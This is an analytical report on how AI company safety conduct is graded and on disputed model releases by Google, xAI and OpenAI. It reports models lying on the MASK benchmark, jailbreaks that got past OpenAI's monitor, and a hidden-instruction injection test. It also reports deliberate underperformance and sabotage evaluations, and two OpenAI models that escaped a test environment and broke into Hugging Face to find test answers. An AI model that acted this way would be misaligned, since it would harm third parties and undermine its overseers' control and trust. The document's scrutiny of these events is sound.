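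Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which they list among the companies with 0% in one place but give 100% in a table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%.

The companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, and detailed security disclosures could help a thief. Some of the sixteen also develop few models, so the pledge barely applies to them. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without weakening their defences.

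Some of the high scores are just as easy to misread. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, but half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies got full marks by default. All sixteen companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

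The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's 83.3% is therefore the share of indicators for which it had published adequate evidence, a lower bar than keeping 83.3% of its promises well.

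Heron's developer would earn the point for reporting safety evaluations by publishing its trial with forty volunteers. A competitor that ran a much better trial with four hundred people but kept the results private would not earn it.

Several companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disputed some of these accounts. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models' abilities and limits fulfilled its pledge to share information. The researchers did not count this because they read the pledge as covering more than what a company tells the public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic had a webpage listing each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken, and the researchers recommended that other companies do the same.

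### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of conduct, including things they never promised to do. The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and bug bounties.
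- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) follows the four dimensions SaferAI uses, but the institute's reviewers do their own grading.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
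- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosures, voluntary codes, incident reports and the company's position on safety laws.

The institute picks indicators on which it can find meaningful differences between companies. It leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored silence on weight security as zero. Leaving it out avoids marking a company down for justified secrecy, but also means that a company isn't marked down for neglecting its security.

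For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public evidence until 3 June and arranged it in a grading sheet for each domain. In April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. The questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and any financial or governance ties between the company and its outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute publishes the replies but can't verify them, and it assumes that companies' official reports are truthful.

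A panel of seven reviewers then graded the companies. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, but the panel also includes Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute asked them to apply absolute standards, so a company couldn't earn a good grade just by beating its rivals.

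The institute converts each letter grade to a number on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count together for as much as the ten on information sharing.

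Anthropic received C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for its framework, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. Those letters give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The institute's figure is 2.66. The most likely explanation is that it rounds each domain's average down to a letter for the scorecard but uses the unrounded average for the total. For example, an average of 2.6 would appear as a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. The institute doesn't publish the unrounded averages, so this is an inference, but it fits the fact that all nine companies have a published total higher than the one calculated from their letter grades.

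Rounding down also explains why OpenAI's score of 2.28 earned a C on the institute's scorecard, since a C+ requires 2.3. The grade appears as a C+ at one point in the text of the same document.

### The grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded six companies in its first edition (2024). The institute added DeepSeek in the summer 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud in the winter 2025 edition, and Mistral in 2026. The index is supposed to appear twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is still the one listed on the institute's homepage.

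| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
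| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has come first in every edition, but no company has scored above a C+. The same three companies have led the others by a wide margin since the summer of 2025. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's improvement came between the first two editions.

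The 2026 panel was most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, whose own documents show the change. For OpenAI, the reviewers pointed to a provision that lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. They concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments and that Meta had backslid, but the institute doesn't quote either company's old and new wording when it discusses the finding.

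In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. None of the three companies offered to stop first, and the institute notes that their positions all depend on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms each could verify.

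Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though it dropped its strongest promise, the pause commitment, during that period. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers also judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and credited its provisions for outside review. The panel had changed too, with two reviewers leaving and one joining. The higher grade would have misled anyone using it to track whether Anthropic was keeping its pause commitment.

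The written findings are often more informative than the grades. In 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial, the kind of experiment that Heron's developer ran, on the flagship model the index assessed. Even with a small trial, Heron's developer would have been ahead of every company assessed on this indicator. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that outside testers had finished only after employees had been using the model widely for a period.

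### Scoring disclosure alone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only what companies tell the public, so a company can earn full marks for describing a dangerous model honestly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the index, and two of them also worked on the White House study, which borrowed its method from the index. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release.

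Stanford (2025) reported in December 2025 that companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency and were particularly poor at disclosing training data and environmental impact. The average had been 58 the year before, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), and 37 in the first assessment, in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

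The average score may have fallen from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers added indicators on training data, usage and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For example, if ten companies had averaged 58 and three newcomers each scored 14, the average would drop to about 48 without any company disclosing less. Measuring how much of the decline came from reduced disclosure would require comparing the same companies on the same indicators.

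### Why the rankings disagree

The White House study and the first AI Safety Index both cover companies' conduct up to late 2024, but they rank the companies differently. OpenAI came first of sixteen in the White House study and third of six in the index. Meta tied for fifth with 66.7% in the White House study and came last in the index with an F.

The difference comes partly from the standards used. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for minimally adequate evidence, while the institute's reviewers could mark a company down for doing something badly. Meta met 71% of the White House indicators on public reporting, yet the reviewers gave it an F for transparency and communication. Anthropic met all of those indicators and got a D+. The subject matter also differs, since the White House commitments contain nothing like the institute's existential safety domain, where Meta received another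 F.

Even two scores for openness can conflict. In December 2025 xAI tied for last place in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, while the institute's panel gave it a C for information sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind. None of the institute's ten indicators in that domain covers training data or computing power, which the Stanford researchers score. One indicator is whether the company completed the institute's survey, which xAI had done. xAI didn't reply to the survey in 2026, and its information sharing grade fell to a D.

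IBM's results show that a score for one kind of conduct may reveal little about another. The company earned 95 for transparency but only 53.3% in the White House study, and it never published a full safety framework under the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. The transparency score is useful to a customer who wants to know what data went into a model, but someone worried about a company losing control of its models would learn more from the institute's comments on existential safety.

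### Problems with the AI Safety Index

The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. The problem is most obvious with smaller and Chinese companies. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports might mean that the companies are well managed, or that employees are too frightened to complain.

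Chinese companies may also publish fewer voluntary commitments because they respond to government rules and draft standards instead. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The reviewers still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for following rules it didn't choose. They concluded that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected China's regulatory environment.

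Expert reviewers can choose how much weight to give each indicator. This lets them count one serious failure more heavily than several minor successes, but they may also judge companies by different standards. The 2026 edition added an indicator on military use, and the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work. But reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, citing its work for the Pentagon and a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Minab.

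Small differences in the totals mean little. If five reviewers grade a domain and one gives a C+ instead of a C, the domain average rises by 0.06 and the company's total by 0.01. Three such choices would equal the 0.03-point difference between OpenAI's C+ in December 2025 and its C in July 2026. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in 2026 is too small to rank one above the other.

Comparing editions is even harder. The Future of Life Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 34 between the first two editions, according to the summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the review panel has also changed. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, and Z.ai's also rose in December 2025 before falling. These companies may have improved and then got worse, or the panel may have been more generous that winter. Outsiders can't check because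 the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to ban developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another covers companies' positions on safety legislation, which Revanur's organisation campaigns for. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it drew the first panel mainly from academia for this reason, though reviewers with no financial interest can still have strong policy views.

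Some reviewers' public comments go well beyond the graded evidence. In the web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Russell claims that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The weakened pledges give companies more freedom to proceed, which is worrying, but they don't show that any company plans to release a system it knows to be unsafe.

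The institute's priorities affect the scores more than the ranking. Recalculating from the published letter grades without existential safety would raise Anthropic from 2.55 to 2.80, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.26 and Google DeepMind from 1.95 to 2.14, leaving their order unchanged. xAI received an F, so Elon Musk's early support for the institute doesn't seem to have helped it.

Mistral made a different objection after coming last in 2026. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can then adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that open models let outsiders scrutinise the technology and prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe.

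The objection is partly valid. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But releasing weights doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework, and Mistral had promised one in Seoul and not delivered it. Releasing weights also doesn't guarantee openness about other things, and Exame reports that DeepSeek and Meta both scored poorly for transparency despite developing open models.

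Customers may not add the controls that Mistral has in mind, so a model's behaviour without them also matters, and testing can measure it directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, attacks models and publishes the results. In one test, Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in content the models were processing. Within fifteen attempts, the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Such tests don't depend on what a company discloses, but they can't show how it decides whether to release a model.

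### Do low grades change anything?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that they showed almost no interest at the start, but more than half now take part. He has an obvious reason to believe the index is influential, and Axios reported no example of a decision it had changed.

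Participation in the survey has grown, though not steadily. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter edition, presented the participation of five leading companies as a win for transparency. Five companies also replied in 2026, this time including Meta but not xAI. The institute had recommended in December 2025 that Meta complete the survey, and Meta's grade for information sharing then rose from D- to D+.

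This is the clearest case of a company doing what the graders asked. However, the institute grades companies partly on whether they complete the survey, so Meta may have raised its score partly by completing it. The reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which could explain its cooperation even if the index had no influence.

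Anthropic made a more substantial change by publishing its whistleblowing policy. The December 2025 edition recorded that Anthropic had promised to publish the policy soon, and it had done so by the next edition. Anthropic made that promise before it received its grade, so the grade can't have prompted it. The survey's questions about whistleblowing may have contributed, but California's new protections for whistleblowers also took effect between the two editions.

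Legal deadlines also complicate the evidence on safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks before the 2026 edition, as the graders wanted, but they were also preparing to comply with American and European rules. The four leading American developers moved away from the institute's recommendation on pausing, where competitive pressure was strongest.

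A more convincing case would be a change that the graders had requested, that no law required and that the company hadn't already planned. It would help to show that similar companies the institute doesn't grade had not made the change, but there are too few frontier developers for a good comparison. Interviews and internal records would be more useful. Wang and colleagues describe how Kogen (2024) studied an older human rights ranking of technology companies by reading the graders' internal documents and interviewing representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the ranking had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to put pressure on companies. The AI Safety Index could help campaigners in the same way, even if no executive changes a policy to improve a grade.

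## Investigating single release decisions

An accusation that a company broke a specific promise in releasing a model is harder to dismiss than a poor grade, which the company can call a difference of opinion about what matters. To make this case, a watchdog quotes the promise, compares it with what the company published about the model, and asks the company to explain any gap. Google, xAI and OpenAI have all faced such accusations since early 2025.

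### Google's missing evaluations

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, and anyone who looked could see that it was missing. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report with each significant new model, and had promised in Seoul to report publicly on how it was carrying out its commitments.

Google said that the release was experimental and that the model card would follow. It published a short card about three weeks after the release and a longer technical report at the end of April. The complaints continued, and in August the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter, signed by sixty British parliamentarians, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments.

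Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. Members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and were exposed to any danger it posed, whatever label Google gave it. But neither commitment set a deadline for the report, so critics could call it late without being able to show that Google had missed a due date.

A second dispute, in February 2026, was about whether Google had tested the right model. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning about a problem. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex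 Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) that Google had released the update "with zero safety discussions whatsoever".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If she is right, the public used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google answered questions by citing its tests of an older one.

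The timing makes a new model plausible but doesn't prove it, because the same model can also score higher by doing more computation on each question. Google's promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much performance improved, whatever the cause, and a score that almost tripled is hard to call immaterial. Evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro from before the improvement could not have measured it, so the spokesperson's first answer was weak.

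The second answer may be a complete defence, because in the passage Gallagher quotes, Google promises to run evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. Google kept its word if the further evaluations covered the severe risks in its framework, but probably didn't if they were routine checks for offensive or inaccurate answers. In the replies Gallagher reports, Google didn't tell the Midas Project which kind they were.

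### xAI's limit on lying

xAI wrote a promise that was much easier to check. In the framework it published in August 2025, it set a numerical limit for releasing a model, based on a benchmark called MASK. This benchmark gives a model a reason to lie and measures how often it contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, with a score of 71.9%.

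xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. There is some sense in this, since a programmer's assistant rarely faces the kind of conversation in which it would be tempted to mislead someone about the facts. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. A programmer who delegates work to such an agent relies on its account of what it has done, so a tendency to lie matters there too. And if xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could have said so in a policy that it had finished only a week before.

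xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit. Gallagher describes its result as an "honesty rate" of 49%. That can't be the right label, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time would not clearly have satisfied a limit of 50% on lying. The figure makes sense only as the share of answers that were dishonest.

A one-point margin is weak evidence that the model was within xAI's limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction. A company that knows the limit can also keep adjusting a model until it passes, and outsiders can't tell from the final score whether the model became more honest in general or only on questions like those in the test. xAI may have taken its limit more seriously the second time, but it didn't concede that the first release had broken it.

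### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI was more guarded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out and had decided to treat the model as High as a precaution.

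OpenAI based this decision on three kinds of test: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one of them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's threshold on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences of a well-protected target.

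A High rating in cybersecurity obliges OpenAI to guard against misuse by its customers. OpenAI described at length how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some users to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, adds that the company redirects suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

Testing found serious weaknesses in these protections. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past OpenAI's monitor and found six methods that worked on all the sample requests. In about ten hours, Britain's AI Security Institute found a single message that got the model to comply with 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, if the institute could make up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged that its layers of protection still "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is all its framework requires. Mowshowitz was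 scathing about these results but didn't call them a breach of the framework, and a breach would be hard to prove because the standard is so loose.

The accusation concerned misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging their research. Misalignment is more worrying in a model that is good at hacking, because the model might be able to defeat the company's own controls. OpenAI requires protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, so it could breach this requirement without releasing the model to the public.

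OpenAI was using the model internally. Its developers announced, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that they had used early versions to debug the model's training and diagnose test results. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but the monitoring reviewed a model's actions only afterwards, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, in which its framework requires it to show that its protections are good enough.

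That would amount to an admission of a breach if the framework required such protections for this model. OpenAI said the framework did not. In a note near the end of the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed them. OpenAI said it had meant that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

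### The two readings of the clause

The disputed words are in a table in the Preparedness Framework, which has a risk column and a safeguards column for each threshold. The risk column for the High cybersecurity threshold has two paragraphs. The first is about criminals carrying out more cyberattacks. The second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and warns that models able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column lists protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

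OpenAI's note is three sentences long and cites only the words "in conjunction with" from the framework. Other parts of the framework are also relevant, and each side could cite them.

| Part of the framework | Reading that favours OpenAI | Reading that favours its critics |
|---|---|---|
| "In conjunction with", in the risk column | Sets a condition: without autonomy, the risk doesn't arise | Explains one reason for the safeguards but doesn't limit them |
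| The safeguards column | Lists protections "specific" to the risks beside them, so they apply only where the risk exists | Requires protections for every High model in large-scale internal use |
| The entry on long-range autonomy in a separate table, which calls for a misalignment report on models with High capabilities | Applies to High models that also have long-range autonomy, and is only a "potential response" | Applies to High models in any tracked area |
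| "Lack of Autonomous Capability", in a list of ways to show that a model is safe | A model without autonomy needs no further protection | OpenAI must demonstrate the lack of autonomy, using evaluations |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | No misalignment safeguards needed | OpenAI needed safeguards of a High standard before using the model widely |

Several readers thought the answer was obvious. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz also found the passage unambiguous, as did Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, according to Gallagher.

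They have the better argument about the main table. The column that lists what OpenAI should do contains no condition, and a reader would naturally look there for the company's obligations. But they overstate how clear the document is. The entry in the separate table could mean that every High model needs a misalignment report, or that only those with long-range autonomy do, and the surrounding text doesn't settle which.

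The list of ways to show that a model is safe is more damaging to OpenAI than the disputed phrase. It suggests, much as OpenAI claims, that a model's lack of autonomy is a legitimate reason to do without other protections. But under the list, OpenAI has to establish that lack of autonomy with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it.

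### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it therefore still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

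Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had treated two uncertain results in opposite ways. OpenAI could rule out neither High capability in cybersecurity nor long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model had the first and lacked the second. It was cautious about cybersecurity, where it had already prepared the protections against misuse. Caution about autonomy would have required protections that it had just described as inadequate. Heron's developer also had to decide whether to assume a capability it couldn't rule out, after its trial with forty volunteers proved inconclusive.

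OpenAI could reply that its framework doesn't require it to treat an ability as present just because it can't rule that ability out. The framework lets it reach a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, and the company's cybersecurity precaution went beyond what the text required. OpenAI might also have argued that a model it was only treating as High didn't trigger the requirement, but it didn't make that argument to Fortune.

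The system card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. The security company Irregular gave the model a set of tasks that involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions. These results support OpenAI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult security problems after tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out to Nolan that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

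OpenAI also had relevant findings from Apollo Research, which tested whether the model could sabotage AI research when instructed to. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that improvements like this may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's defence on autonomy was such an argument. The tasks were short, and Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide the sabotage from someone watching for it. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly, though it sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge tests.

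None of these tests measures long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, so they do not settle the question. OpenAI could have answered or at least narrowed it. In April 2025 the company listed long-range autonomy among the abilities it would learn to measure, but ten months later it was still relying on substitute tests.

### What came of the complaint

The allegation carried legal weight because five weeks earlier SB 53 had made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when it likes, and requires only that it follow the plan and tell the truth about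 it.

OpenAI was free to amend the framework in January to say that the safeguards depended on autonomy. The critics would then have complained that OpenAI had weakened its promise, rather than broken it. OpenAI has a procedure for such amendments, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The note in the model's system card, which appeared on the day of the release, did not amend the framework.

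Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but he finds it awkward that the company got into trouble because it had made a good commitment and then admitted that its monitoring fell short of it. A rival that had never mentioned misalignment would not have faced the same accusation. He also doubts that the law deters anyone, since he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid the fines at stake.

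OpenAI had already promised, in the system card's note, to clarify its intended meaning in a later version of the framework. That would change the policy to match what the company had done.

### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical threshold

The argument about autonomy returned in July 2026, with much more at stake, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. METR later published its own investigation.

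Encode and the Midas Project asked whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards before going further. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition pointed to Critical.

A model reaches the threshold if it finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

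Johnston conceded to Nolan that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough to count as "all severity levels". The first definition also refers to "many" systems, and a single incident involves few. Neither objection applies to the second definition, which depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether the strategy was new. The models had apparently received no instruction to attack the company, which is even less direction than the definition allows for. A strict reader could still say that a success against one company doesn't establish a general ability.

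OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said OpenAI was reviewing it with outside advisers and a board committee, and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

The rating mattered because it would trigger OpenAI's promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. That promise is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI writes the standard and can lift the halt by finishing it, although it separately requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026,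 when it said that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity when it released the model in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). This is the only one of the six cases in which a company applied the label that its critics had been asking about. However, OpenAI applied it to Astra after more testing, and Nolan doesn't name the unreleased model involved in July. The rating shows that OpenAI was willing to use its top category, but it doesn't settle Calvin's question about whether development should already have stopped in July.

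The incident also undermined OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, at least as it applied to newer models. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models involved in the breach had reportedly worked on their own for days. If that counts as long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the clause. Johnston made this point to Nolan and asked where the safeguards were.

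The breach alone doesn't answer him, because OpenAI may have had safeguards that it believed met the High standard but that failed, which is a different fault from having none. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the Safeguards Report that OpenAI gave its advisory group before it began using the models widely, if it wrote one. The incident also doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were newer and more capable. But it makes OpenAI's lack of a good test for autonomy look much more serious.

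### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, between these two disputes, OpenAI published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan and Forlini describe it as the document that SB 53 requires. Under it, OpenAI assigns each new model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk. The tier determines which protections OpenAI has committed to provide.

OpenAI released three major models over the next four months: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards should have included twelve tier ratings in all, but The Midas Project found none. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini also report that the tiers appear nowhere in the cards.

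OpenAI again said that it was confident of its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed all these models under the Preparedness Framework, so it could argue that it had done the work and reported it under different headings. Comparing the two documents shows how far that argument holds.

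| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity, with High and Critical thresholds |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry; none for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None, since OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 |
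| Loss of control | No category of its own, though the self-improvement thresholds and several research topics touch on it |

A generous reader could convert Astra's Critical rating into a top tier for cyber offence and work out most of the second tier from the biology results. There is nothing to convert into a tier for the other two risks. The Midas Project focused on loss of control, two months after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment.

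This complaint is simpler than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because readers only have to check whether the tiers are there, not interpret a disputed phrase or judge how autonomous a model is. OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally and kept them private, and the dispute would then be about whether it was obliged to publish them. But it didn't offer that explanation in the statements that Nolan and Forlini quote, and there is no obvious security reason to withhold a tier number between one and three.

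OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework may also have changed which promises California can enforce. In February, the Midas Project argued that breaking the Preparedness Framework was illegal. By July, Nolan was calling that framework a voluntary commitment. If the Frontier Governance Framework is now the only policy that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could depart from the Preparedness Framework's misalignment clause without breaking state law, though nobody has tested this. Anthropic had similarly separated its detailed voluntary policy from a less detailed legal one. Unusually, OpenAI's legal policy covers two dangers for which its voluntary policy has no thresholds, and OpenAI published no rating for either.

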